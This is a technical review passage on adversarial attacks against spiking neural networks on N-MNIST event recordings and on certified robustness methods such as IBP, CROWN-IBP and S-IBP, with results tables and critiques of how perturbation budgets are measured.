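*DVS-Attacks* (Marchisio, Pira and colleagues, 2021) tested five attacks on spiking networks. The abstract reports results on "the MNIST dataset", but the experiments used N-MNIST, so the inputs were camera recordings, not images converted to spikes. The N-MNIST network had two fully connected layers and a clean accuracy of 95%.

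Three of the attacks add events at the edges of the picture and use no gradients. The frame attack fills every border pixel, in both polarities and at every time step, and reduced accuracy to 8%. The corner attack fills two pixels in one corner, tries the other corners, and then uses more pixels until the network makes a mistake. The dash attack fills only two neighbouring pixels at a time and tries one position after another. The corner and dash attacks each reduced accuracy to 0%. A fourth, the sparse attack, uses gradients and reduced accuracy to 4%.

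Marchisio and colleagues set no numerical limit on the changes, which can be large. The 34×34 grid has 132 border pixels. With time steps of one millisecond, filling them for 300 milliseconds takes 132 × 2 × 300 = 79,200 events, about 19 times the number in an average N-MNIST recording. The dash attack would need 2 × 2 × 300 = 1,200, or 29% of the average. The corner and dash attacks also continue until the network has misclassified every recording, so an accuracy of 0% is a poor measure of how much change the network can withstand. The number of events needed to fool it on each recording would be more informative.

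Two filters designed to remove camera noise were tried as defences. The background activity filter deletes an event if no neighbouring pixel was active shortly before it. The mask filter deletes all events from any pixel whose event count over the whole recording exceeds a threshold T.

The background activity filter restored accuracy to over 90% against the sparse attack at many settings, but it did little against the frame, corner and dash attacks on N-MNIST. The mask filter with a large T worked well against all four. A pixel that fires at every time step is easy to detect, and deleting pixels at the edge removes little of the digit.

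The mask filter looked like a good defence only because these four attacks were not adapted to the filters. The fifth, the mask-filter-aware dash attack, fills each pair of pixels for a limited number of time steps before moving to the next, so no pixel has an unusually high event count. When T was at least as large as this limit, accuracy on N-MNIST was below 2%. A lower T removes more of the added events but also deletes real ones. With a limit of 10 steps, accuracy was at most 30% even at the best filter setting, at least 65 percentage points below its clean value.

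### Choosing which cells to flip

Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2025), in *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, searched for small sets of flips anywhere in the recording. They used time steps of one millisecond, which gives N-MNIST 2 × 34 × 34 × 300 = 693,600 cells. (In one place, their text also says "MNIST" for these recordings.)

Their input-specific attack assigns each cell a flip probability and flips the cells whose probability is above 0.5. It runs the network on the result and adjusts the probabilities to reduce a loss with three parts. The first part limits the number of changes, the second lowers the spike count of the output neuron that originally won, and the third makes a different neuron win by a set margin. The gradient calculation skips the 0.5 cut-off, as BPDA does with rounding. The attack averaged 114 rounds and 2.3 seconds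 per recording.

The network had a clean accuracy of 98.19%. Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked 69,369 correctly classified recordings and succeeded on all of them, with an average perturbation of 0.0305%. N-MNIST has only 10,000 test recordings, so at least 59,369 of these came from the training set. The average is therefore mostly over training recordings, which robustness tests normally leave out.

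It is also unclear at first what the 0.0305% is a percentage of. The introduction defines perturbation size as a share of the input spikes, which would make it about one event per recording. The formula divides by the number of cells, which makes it about 212 flips. That is the more plausible reading, and 212 flips are about 5% of the events in an average recording. (The formula as printed leaves out the two polarities. If the calculation did too, the number of flips is 106.)

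The choice of denominator also exaggerates the improvement over earlier attacks. Raptis and Stratigopoulos compare their 0.0305% with 0.1845% for SpikeFool, an attack by Büchel and others that succeeded on 99.53% of 1,000 recordings. SpikeFool's percentage corresponds to 256 flips in a grid with 60 time steps and 138,720 cells. The new attack made about 17% fewer flips in a grid with five times as many cells, so its percentage is about a sixth of SpikeFool's. Raptis and Stratigopoulos point out that the larger grid is harder to search, but the percentages still can't be compared directly.

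Both these attacks take time on each recording. A universal attack adds one pattern, prepared in advance, to every recording, so it can run in real time. To make the pattern, Raptis and Stratigopoulos ran the whole dataset through the network, added up the gradients at the input, converted the sums to probabilities and rounded them to zeros and ones. On a dataset of hand and arm gestures filmed with an event camera, the pattern fooled the network on 87.66% of recordings.

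For N-MNIST, the universal pattern fills 0.45% of the 693,600 cells, or about 3,120. That is three-quarters of the number of events in an average recording, though the pattern is described as sparse.

### Moving events in time

*Time Is All It Takes* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks binned recordings by moving existing spikes to other time bins, without adding or deleting any. Each spike stays at the same pixel and keeps its polarity. The attack cannot move two spikes into the same cell, because a binary grid would store them as one and the total would fall. Each pixel therefore has as many ON and OFF spikes after the attack as before, so a mask filter that counted these spikes would delete the same pixels from the original and attacked recordings.

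There are three possible budgets. Suppose a pixel has spikes in bins 2, 5 and 9, and the attack moves them to bins 3, 5 and 7. Two spikes have moved, the largest shift is two bins, and the total shift is three bins. Yu and colleagues limit one of these quantities at a time, and the last two apply to the whole recording:

- the largest shift of any one spike (B∞)
- the total shift of all spikes (B₁)
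- the number of spikes moved (B₀)

The search gives every spike a probability for each bin it could move to. It makes the possible moves in order of probability, skipping any move into a full cell, until the budget runs out. The network then classifies the resulting recording. To calculate the gradient, the attack uses a blurred version that spreads each spike over several bins according to its probabilities. This applies the idea behind BPDA to time. With the blurred version alone, the success rate in one test on gestures fell from 98.5% to 84.3%.

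Yu and colleagues attacked three undefended spiking networks on N-MNIST with ten time bins, using 1,000 correctly classified recordings. These are the success rates on binary grids:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Each spike up to 1 bin | Total shift 500 | Total shift 1,000 | 200 spikes moved | 300 moved | 400 moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | 99.06% | 100% | 58.9% | 100% | 13.0% | 53.1% | 98.5% |
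| ResNet-18 | 99.62% | 100% | 69.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 100% | 100% |
| VGGSNN | 99.64% | 98.9% | 26.4% | 94.7% | 18.3% | 81.8% | 99.8% |

The ConvNet looks robust at 200 moves and broken at 400, so a test at a single budget could support either conclusion. The ranking of the two networks also depends on the type of budget. The ConvNet withstands 300 moves better than VGGSNN, but VGGSNN withstands a total shift of 500 better than the ConvNet.

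The one-bin limit still allows large changes to a recording, since every spike may move. Yu and colleagues argue that retiming is realistic because real cameras have timestamp noise. But with ten bins over a 300-millisecond recording, each bin lasts 30 milliseconds, so moving an event by one bin can require anything from a few microseconds, if the event is next to the boundary, to 30 milliseconds. A limit measured in bins therefore doesn't show whether camera noise could cause such shifts.

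The effect of a given total shift also depends on the width of the time bins. On gesture recordings, a total shift of 8,000 bins fooled VGGSNN 98.5% of the time when each recording was divided into ten bins and 29.1% of the time when it was divided into forty. With forty bins, shifting an event by one bin moves it a quarter as far in time, and the events fill more cells.

Yu and colleagues also tested integer grids, which store the number of events in each cell, and found them consistently more robust than binary grids when the attack's total shift or number of moves was limited. On N-MNIST, however, the difference depends on the network. At 300 moves, the attack's success rate against VGGSNN was 11.2% on an integer grid and 81.8% on a binary one. Against the ConvNet, it was 56.1% on an integer grid and 53.1% on a binary one, a difference within the sampling margin.

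Yu and colleagues tested simple defences on gesture recordings, not on N-MNIST, and found that they worked poorly. Moderate noise filtering lowered clean accuracy by tens of percentage points and hardly reduced the attack's success. Adversarial training on binary grids lowered VGGSNN's clean accuracy from 95% to at best 48%.

### How grouping can make an attack invisible

A change in timing may be obvious in one version of a recording and absent from another. Dipu, Miah and colleagues (2026) based an attack on this difference in *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property*. They divided each N-MNIST recording into 150 bins of 2 milliseconds for the network under attack. They also grouped every ten bins into a 20-millisecond window, as a separate program checking for tampering might do.

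Moving an event from 4 to 16 milliseconds changes the fine grid but not the number of events in the first window, because both times fall in that window. A program that receives only the window counts gets the same input before and after such an attack, so no detector can find the attack from that input.

This leaves the attacker a lot of freedom. If a window has S bins, S − 1 of their counts can vary independently while the total stays fixed. With S = 10, that is nine-tenths of the fine grid's dimensions, or 312,120 out of 346,800. (Counts have to be whole numbers and can't be negative, so the attacker can't use all of this freedom.)

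The attack, called Null, estimates the benefit of moving an event from bin s to bin s′ as the gradient of the loss at s′ minus the gradient at s. It makes the most promising moves within each window and recalculates the gradient several times along the way. Dipu and colleagues tested it on 1,000 N-MNIST recordings, 100 per digit, counting only those that the network initially classified correctly. One target was a small spiking network. The other was a GRU, a conventional network that carries a memory from one time step to the next. The success rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

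| Network | 5% of events moved | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 8.7% | 23.1% | 54.8% | 75.9% |
| GRU | 66.1% | 90.7% | 98.4% | 99.5% |

Random moves within the windows succeeded less than 0.6% of the time at every budget. They were also shorter, averaging about 7 milliseconds compared with 9 to 12 for the attack, so distance could explain part of the gap. A stricter comparison on gesture recordings suggests that distance matters little. The control applied the attack's shifts to randomly chosen events and fooled the GRU 2.2% of the time at a 10% budget, compared with 98.7% for the attack.

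The attack can be weaker when it has to preserve the window counts to stay invisible. On 100 N-MNIST recordings with a 20% budget, it fooled the spiking network 50% of the time with this constraint and 100% of the time without it. It fooled the GRU every time in both cases.

The attack is invisible only when the events are grouped into those particular windows. When Dipu and colleagues shifted the windows by one fine bin on the modified gesture recordings, the counts differed from those of the original recording by 8.1% of the total. With windows half as wide, the difference was 14.4%. Requiring the attack to preserve the counts under three window positions at once reduced its success rate against a spiking convolutional network from 74.9% to 37.2%. The attack remained almost as successful against the GRU, so checking several groupings isn't a complete defence.

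Grouping events into bins also affects the network under attack. If a network uses ten 30-millisecond bins, moving events within a bin doesn't change its input and so can't affect its output, but the same movement may fool a network with finer bins. Two N-MNIST networks with different bins therefore differ in what an attacker can change, even if the budget is the same number of events. The retiming attack of Yu and colleagues has to move spikes between bins to have any effect, so anyone who compares the ten bins can see its changes, although each pixel's total stays the same.

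### Converting budgets between cells and events

Liang and colleagues' largest N-MNIST budget, ε = 0.0015, is about 35 of the 23,120 cells in a recording with ten time bins. Yu and colleagues' largest limit on moved spikes is 400, or 14.2% of the spikes, which implies about 2,800 spikes per recording. The average recording has about 4,170 events, and the difference is probably due to events that share a cell.

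Measured in flipped cells, the second budget is at most about 23 times as large as the first. The percentages 0.15% and 14.2% differ by a factor of about 95, but they can't be compared directly because the first is a share of all cells and the second a share of the full ones. The first budget's 35 cells equal about 1.2% of the spikes. The second budget's 400 moves equal 1.7% of all cells, or up to 3.5% if each move flips two cells.

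The same conversion for the other attacks gives:

| Attack on N-MNIST | Cells changed | Share of all cells | Change as a share of spikes or events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, ε = 0.0015 | 35 | 0.15% | 1.2% |
| Yu and colleagues, 400 moves | up to 800 | up to 3.5% | 14.2% |
| Raptis and Stratigopoulos, input-specific | 212 | 0.03% | 5% |
| Raptis and Stratigopoulos, universal | 3,120 | 0.45% | 75% |
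| Dipu and colleagues, 10% of events | up to about 830 | up to 0.24% | 10% |

The last column is based on 2,800 spikes for the first two rows and 4,170 events for the others. For moves, it counts the events moved. The shares of all cells are small partly because most cells are empty, and finer time bins make them smaller. The share of events is less sensitive to the binning, so it better shows how much of the recording has changed.

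The first row may be wrong, because Liang and colleagues' preprint limits the changes in each attack iteration but gives neither a limit on the total nor the number of iterations. The limit per iteration is the input size times ε/2 for fully connected networks and ε/6 for convolutional ones. For the convolutional network at ε = 0.0015, this is 23,120 × 0.0015 / 6, or about six cells. The input size must cover all ten time bins, because a single bin of 2,312 cells would give a limit of less than one cell.

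Six iterations that each changed six new cells would use up the nominal budget of 35. Twenty iterations would change up to 116 cells, and a hundred up to 578, unless the code also limits the total. The attack errors of Liang and colleagues therefore can't be compared with the success rates of other N-MNIST attacks until someone determines the total number of changed cells by checking the code or rerunning the attack.

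### From pixel budgets to cell budgets

For a recording, ε is the fraction of cells that an attacker may change. Liang and colleagues use the same symbol for images because varying each pixel's brightness by up to ε/2 either way makes a fraction ε of the encoded cells uncertain. Their encoder draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel at each time step, and the pixel spikes if its brightness is higher than that number. With ε = 0.2, an attacker can set a pixel of brightness 0.5 anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A random number below 0.4 always produces a spike, and one above 0.6 never does. Between the two, the result depends on the brightness the attacker chooses. The probability of such a draw is 0.2, which equals ε.

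An MNIST image encoded over ten time steps has 784 × 10 = 7,840 cells. At ε = 0.19, the formula gives about 1,490 uncertain cells, compared with 35 in a recording at ε = 0.0015.

Not every uncertain cell changes in an attack. An attacker who brightens a mid-grey pixel by ε/2 affects only the draws just above its original value, so on average a fraction ε/2 of its cells changes. The formula fails for black and white pixels, because brightness can't go below 0 or above 1. For a black pixel, the interval runs only from 0 to ε/2, which halves the uncertain fraction. Liang and colleagues ignore such cases because ε is usually very small, but MNIST images have large black backgrounds and an ε of 0.19 isn't very small. A typical digit therefore probably has closer to 745 uncertain cells than 1,490.

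The attacks also differ in what the attacker controls. In a recording, the attacker can pick the cells that do the most damage, whereas in an image the attacker picks the brightness of each pixel and the random draws determine which cells change. So equal values of ε don't mean equally strong attacks.

Most image papers allow a change of ε in either direction, so their interval is 2ε wide and makes up to 2ε of the cells uncertain. An ordinary budget of 0.1 corresponds to 0.2 in Liang and colleagues' notation. But they define their interval when describing the bounds used in training. For the attack on images, they say only that they clip each image to keep it within "the boundary", which leaves two possible readings of their largest MNIST budget:

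| Reading of ε = 0.19 | Largest change per pixel | Uncertain cells for a mid-grey pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Interval of total width ε | 0.095 (24 grey levels) | 19% |
| Up to ε in either direction | 0.19 (48 grey levels) | 38% |

The choice of reading affects how Liang and colleagues' results compare with others. Their undefended convolutional network had an attack error of 50.7% at this budget. The undefended network that Hummel and colleagues attacked with PGD had an error of about 25% at an ordinary budget of 0.10 and 94% at 0.20. Liang and colleagues' network was therefore easier to fool than that one on the first reading, but much harder to fool on the second.

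## Proofs of robustness and their limits

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Certificates use the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of another class. If the margin against every other class stays above zero for all permitted versions of an input, the network classifies all of them correctly.

Finding the smallest possible margin is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly for every network. Most certificates instead calculate a lower bound on it. The input is safe if this bound is positive, but may or may not be safe if it is negative.

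### Interval bounds

The simplest method is interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, write each interval as a centre μ and a radius r. At the input, μ is the image and r is ε for every pixel. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

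μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W|·r,

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. The new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. Most of the networks in this work then apply a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It never decreases, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of the interval, and [−1, 3] becomes [0, 3].

The two-pixel classifier that illustrated FGSM computes s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and is correct when s is positive. For the image (0.6, 0.3), the score's interval has centre 0.3 and radius 5ε. At ε = 0.05 the score lies between 0.05 and 0.55, which proves the image is safe. At ε = 0.1 it lies between −0.2 and 0.8, and FGSM reached −0.2, so the bound is exact.

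The bounds become looser with more layers because IBP treats neurons as if they could vary independently. Suppose an input x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two hidden neurons both output x, and the final score is the first neuron's output minus the second's, plus 0.1. The score is always 0.1. But IBP combines the lowest value of the first neuron with the highest value of the second and gets a lower limit of 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.1, so it can't prove that the score is positive.

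### CROWN and CROWN-IBP

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps track of how neurons depend on the same input. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that is never above the function and one that is never below it. Let l and u be the lowest and highest possible inputs to the ReLU. If both are positive, or both negative, the ReLU is already a straight line over the whole interval. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and CROWN uses

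αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

with α = 1 if u is larger than |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. For l = −1 and u = 3, the lower line is z and the upper line is 0.75z + 0.75.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the neuron's weight is positive and with its upper line if the weight is negative. It repeats this for each earlier layer until it has a linear function of the pixels, a·x′ + c, that is never above the margin. The lowest value of this function within the budget is

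a·x − ε·Σ|aᵢ| + c.

In the example with two identical neurons, the two x terms cancel and CROWN finds the exact score of 0.1.

CROWN's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, because it finds l and u for every hidden neuron by running a separate backward calculation from each one. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) combines CROWN with IBP in a method called CROWN-IBP, which takes the limits for the hidden neurons from IBP and runs the backward calculation only from the last layer. For ten classes, this takes about ten times as much computation as running the network once, while the computation for ordinary CROWN also grows with the number of hidden neurons.

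Researchers can use such bounds to train a network as well as to check it. Adversarial training with PGD raises the margin on the worst images that an attack has found, whereas certified training raises a lower bound on the margin over all permitted images. In CROWN-IBP training this bound is

m = (1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP.

A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. Training starts with β = 1 because interval bounds are very loose on an untrained network. On MNIST, it ends with β = 0. The loss also includes an ordinary term for clean images, and the perturbation budget rises gradually from zero.

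It may seem odd to finish with the cruder method. But a network can learn weights that make its interval bounds tight, and other certificates may then do worse. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with IBP and calculated their certified error in three ways:

| Dataset | ε | IBP | CROWN | Convex adversarial polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
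| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 23.49% | 36.85% | 44.64% |

The convex adversarial polytope, an earlier method, also uses straight lines. All three numbers in a row are valid upper bounds for the same network, so the lowest is the most informative. CROWN can be looser than IBP because its lower line for an unstable neuron may fall below zero. With l = −1 and u = 3, it allows an output of −1, which a ReLU can't produce and IBP rules out.

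Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse networks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it keeps the weights too small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites another explanation, that tighter bounds cause sudden jumps in the training loss, which make it harder to minimise. IBP is also fast. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues found that one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the polytope method.

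### Certified and attack error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

The original papers reported these results, which are now mainly of historical interest:

| Training | Dataset | ε | Clean error | Attack error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% |
| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | MNIST | 0.1 | 1.17% | 1.81% | 2.24% |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% |
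| CROWN-IBP, Zhang and colleagues | MNIST | 0.3 | 1.82% | 6.05% | 7.02% |
| IBP, Zhang and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | not given | not given | 23.49% |

For comparison, the undefended MNIST network of Gowal and colleagues had an error of 0.65% on unperturbed images. Under attack, its error rose to 27.72% at ε = 0.1 and 99.63% at ε = 0.3. Both papers used 200 steps of PGD.

The two certified errors on MNIST at ε = 0.1 are similar, but Gowal and colleagues used an exact solver with a limit of ten minutes per image, while Zhang and colleagues used only interval bounds. When both networks are certified with interval bounds alone, the IBP network's certified error is 2.92% at ε = 0.1 and 8.21% at ε = 0.3, which is 0.7 and 1.2 percentage points higher than CROWN-IBP's.

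The Fashion-MNIST network is certified to misclassify at most 23.49% of the test images under any attack with ε = 0.1. There is no attack error to give a lower bound on the worst-case error. A small network of the same design had a certified error of 5.83% on MNIST at the same ε, about a quarter as high.

The most recent benchmark for certified training comes from Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, which appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They trained every method on the same seven-layer convolutional network, tuned each one carefully and used the same verifier throughout. Converted from accuracies to errors, some of the MNIST results are:

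| Training | Clean, ε = 0.1 | Attack, ε = 0.1 | Certified, ε = 0.1 | Clean, ε = 0.3 | Attack, ε = 0.3 | Certified, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.53% | 1.03% | about 100% | 0.57% | 6.17% | about 100% |
| IBP | 1.13% | 1.73% | 1.74% | 1.46% | 5.70% | 6.20% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.06% | 1.77% | 1.79% | 1.52% | 5.71% | 6.10% |
| SABR | 0.92% | 1.53% | 1.60% | 1.34% | 5.54% | 6.32% |
| TAPS | 0.84% | 1.42% | 1.48% | 1.44% | 5.34% | 6.05% |
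| MTL-IBP | 0.82% | 1.56% | 1.63% | 1.26% | 5.45% | 6.10% |

The last three methods mix certified and adversarial training. SABR finds an adversarial image with PGD and applies IBP only to a small box around it. TAPS uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses. None of these losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because the verifier checks the trained network separately. Melis and colleagues have since tried a variant in which the network is also trained to imitate an adversarially trained one, and they report the best certified results so far on several benchmarks.

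Careful tuning mattered more than the choice of method. At ε = 0.3, tuning reduced the best certified error for IBP from 6.90% to 6.20%. TAPS is only 0.15 points better, which is well within the sampling margin of about ±0.5 points for such an error rate on 10,000 images. The newer methods had a clearer advantage on CIFAR-10 at the smaller of its two perturbation budgets.

Certified training cost less than one point of clean accuracy compared with PGD training. At ε = 0.3 the certified networks in the table even had slightly lower attack errors than the PGD-trained one. (EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, had a lower attack error still, at 4.98%.)

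### What the gap between the two errors means

The gap between attack error and certified error is the share of undecided images. For the IBP networks in *CTBENCH*, the gap is 1 image in 10,000 at ε = 0.1 and 50 in 10,000 at ε = 0.3, so their worst-case errors are known almost exactly.

For the PGD-trained network, nearly every image is undecided, so the certified error of about 100% doesn't mean that nearly every image has an adversarial version. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten images, and it proved none of them safe. Ten images are a small sample, though. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of all images, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time.

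The gap between attack results and proven bounds can come from a weak attack or a loose proof. Gowal and colleagues show an example of a weak attack at ε = 0.1. PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts failed to change a network's classification of an image of an 8, but an exhaustive search found a perturbation within this limit that made the network classify the image as a 2.

An exact verifier reduces the looseness by splitting each unstable neuron into two cases, negative input and positive input. The ReLU is a straight line in each case, so the verifier doesn't need to approximate it. But each split can double the number of cases, so 20 unstable neurons can produce about a million. Verifiers therefore stop at a time limit and count unresolved images as unproved.

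*Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) shows that the choice of verifier can change the certified error of the same network. For one IBP-trained network at ε = 0.2, PGD found adversarial examples for 42 of 300 MNIST images. A leading verifier based on CROWN proved 245 images safe and left 13 undecided, while the paper's new verifier proved 250 safe and left eight undecided. This lowered the certified error from 18.3% to 16.7%.

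The verifier also has to suit the training method. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a certificate based on linear programming covered 88% of MNIST images at ε = 0.1 for a network trained with that kind of certificate in mind, but only 42% for a network trained with a different kind. A researcher who used this certificate alone could conclude that the second network was much less robust, when it might only be harder to certify.

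Certified robustness also varies between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared MNIST networks that differed only in their random starting point. Their certified robustness had a standard deviation of more than 20 percentage points, while the largest improvement reported in eleven papers on the subject was 9.85 points. Carefully tuned certified training may vary less, but a small improvement from a single run is still weak evidence.

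A correct proof may not apply exactly to the program that runs the network, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round each result. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) includes this rounding in its proof, which bounds how fast the network's scores can change with the input. For a Fashion-MNIST network with 89.10% clean accuracy, four versions of the calculation certified correct answers on 78.5% to 79.5% of the 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.25. This can't be compared with the IBP result at ε = 0.1, because certificates of this type usually limit the ℓ2 distance, under which a budget of 0.25 allows a much smaller overall change.

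A certificate shows that the network gives an image's dataset label to every permitted perturbation of that image, but a person might label some of the perturbed images differently.

### Bounds for spiking neurons

Liang and colleagues adapted these methods to spiking networks as S-IBP and S-CROWN. This required new bounds for three operations: the weighted sum of incoming spikes, the firing decision, and the decay or reset of the membrane potential. Below, superscripts l and u mark the lowest and highest possible values, and θ is the firing threshold.

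The weighted sum is the easiest. An incoming spike can be certain, ruled out or uncertain. S-IBP adds up the weights of the certain spikes, then adds the positive weights of the uncertain ones for the upper limit and the negative ones for the lower limit:

upper limit = (certain weights) + (positive uncertain weights)

lower limit = (certain weights) + (negative uncertain weights).

S-CROWN keeps the sum as it is, because it is already linear.

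For the firing decision, S-IBP checks both ends of the potential's interval. If both are below the threshold, the neuron can't fire, and if both have reached it, the neuron must fire. Otherwise the output s can be 0 or 1. In that case S-CROWN encloses the step between two lines, and the choice depends on which end of the interval is closer to the threshold:

- if the upper end is closer, 0 ≤ s ≤ (m − mˡ) / (θ − mˡ)
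- if the lower end is closer or they are equally close, (m − θ) / (mᵘ − θ) ≤ s ≤ 1,

where m is the potential.

The third operation determines how much potential remains for the next step. It is z = m(1 − s), because a spike resets the potential to zero. The network then multiplies z by the decay factor. When firing is uncertain, S-IBP allows any z from min(0, mˡ) to θ. S-CROWN uses

(1 − s)·mˡ ≤ z ≤ (1 − s)·θ,

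which preserves the fact that a neuron that fires keeps nothing.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 0.25 and receives one certain spike of weight 0.2 and one uncertain spike of weight 0.1. Its potential m lies in the interval [0.2, 0.3]. The neuron does not fire at 0.2 but fires at 0.3, so S-IBP gives an output of 0 or 1. Both ends of the interval are 0.05 from the threshold, so S-CROWN's lower line is 20(m − 0.25). This line gives the correct value of 1 at m = 0.3, but it gives −1 at m = 0.2, where the output can't be below zero. The line is steep because the interval is narrow, and the slopes of such lines multiply across successive layers.

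Now suppose that only the certain spike arrives at each later step, so no new uncertainty enters. The decay factor is also 0.25. If the neuron stayed silent at the first step, it carries over 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, reaches 0.25 at the second and fires. (In this model, reaching the threshold is enough.) If it fired at the first step, it starts the second from zero, reaches only 0.2 and stays silent. In both cases it then fires at every other step:

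| Uncertain spike at step 1 | Steps at which the neuron fires | Spikes in 3 steps | Spikes in 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1 | 5 |
| Present | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2 | 5 |
| S-IBP bounds | any | 0 to 3 | 0 to 10 |

After ten steps, the neuron has fired five times with or without the uncertain spike. S-IBP can't show this because, at each later step, it allows the neuron to carry over anything from 0 to 0.0625. The potential then lies between 0.2 and 0.2625, so firing remains uncertain. One uncertain input spike has become ten uncertain output spikes, which all go on to the next layer. S-CROWN keeps more of the connection between firing and resetting, but it also has to approximate an uncertain firing decision at every step.

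This is why Liang and colleagues calculated the bounds over three time steps, although their networks classify over ten. This works because a spiking network uses the same weights at every step. Of the numbers of steps they tried with the convolutional network on MNIST, three gave the best combination of clean accuracy and training loss. With too few steps, the bounds don't capture how the potential develops over time, and with too many they become too loose. More steps also slow training. With one, three and five steps, each pass through the training data took 2.6, 7.7 and 12.9 times as long as in ordinary training.

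### Why S-IBP and S-CROWN give no guarantee for a test input

The method resembles certified training, but Liang and colleagues say themselves that it doesn't guarantee robustness for either kind of input.

For event recordings, the method chooses the uncertain cells at random before calculating the bounds. On N-MNIST, with the training budget of 0.005, it chooses about 12 of the 2,312 cells at each time step. The bounds cover every combination of changes to the chosen cells, but an attacker can choose other cells, and there are more than 10^112 ways to pick 35 cells from a whole recording.

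Liang and colleagues go too far in concluding that the search space for such a budget "cannot be bounded". If an attacker can change k cells, the weighted sum of a first-layer neuron can rise by at most the k largest increases that single cells can produce. S-IBP could start from that limit and give a valid guarantee, though probably a very loose one, because it would let the attacker use the whole budget on each neuron separately.

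Images are hard to certify because their random encoding can produce almost any pattern of spikes, even without an attack. The method calculates its bounds for one set of random numbers, which it uses for both the darkest and brightest permitted versions of the image. These bounds would certify a network that used those numbers every time and ran for three steps, but the actual network draws new numbers for each classification and runs for ten steps.

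S-IBP and S-CROWN are therefore a training method, and the evidence that they work is that attack error fell by up to 37.7 points. On Fashion-MNIST, the convolutional network also became harder to attack at budgets well above its training budget of 0.005. Liang and colleagues suggest that this may be because the bounds are loose and so cover more changes than the nominal budget allows. If so, the training budget is a poor guide to the size of attack that the network can withstand.

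### Guarantees for spiking networks

Randomized smoothing can guarantee the robustness of a network with random encoding. The researcher runs the network many times on the same input, with new random noise each time, and takes the most common answer. If one class has a large enough majority, a small change to the input can't change that answer.

*RSC-SNN* (2024) argues that rate encoding is equivalent to randomized smoothing and that this explains why rate-encoded networks resist attacks. It then develops a new encoding based on smoothing and supports it with attack results. A robustness certificate also requires calculating how large a perturbation can be without changing the majority vote over noisy inputs.

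A simple version follows from the encoder. Suppose the network gives the correct answer with probability p, and an attacker changes the brightness of pixel i by δᵢ. If the encoder used the same random numbers for both images, a given cell would differ with probability |δᵢ|. Over T time steps, the chance of any difference at all is at most T·Σ|δᵢ|, so the probability of the correct answer can't fall by more than that. The correct answer keeps its majority if

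p − T·Σ|δᵢ| > 0.5.

p is estimated from repeated runs, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If the network answers correctly in 1,000 out of 1,000 runs, p is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence. With ten time steps, the guarantee then covers brightness changes that add up to at most about 0.049, or 12 grey levels, over the whole image. An ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.1 can change the image by a total of 78.4, about 1,600 times as much.

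More careful proofs can use the noise on grey pixels to give stronger guarantees. They gain little on black pixels, which have no noise to mask a change. Ordinary rate encoding is therefore a poor source of smoothing noise for MNIST images, which are mostly black.

Network size is not the main obstacle for smoothing, because smoothing only requires running the network many times. But the guarantee applies to the majority vote over those runs, not to the answer from a single run.

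Exact verification avoids this statistical uncertainty. According to *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (2026), Banerjee and others (2023) expressed the behaviour of the neurons and the permitted changes as a problem for a mathematical solver. Seong and others (2024) added a direct search through a finite set of shifts in spike timing, which can stop at the first shift that changes the network's answer. If a complete search finds none, the answer is certain to stay the same for every shift in the set.

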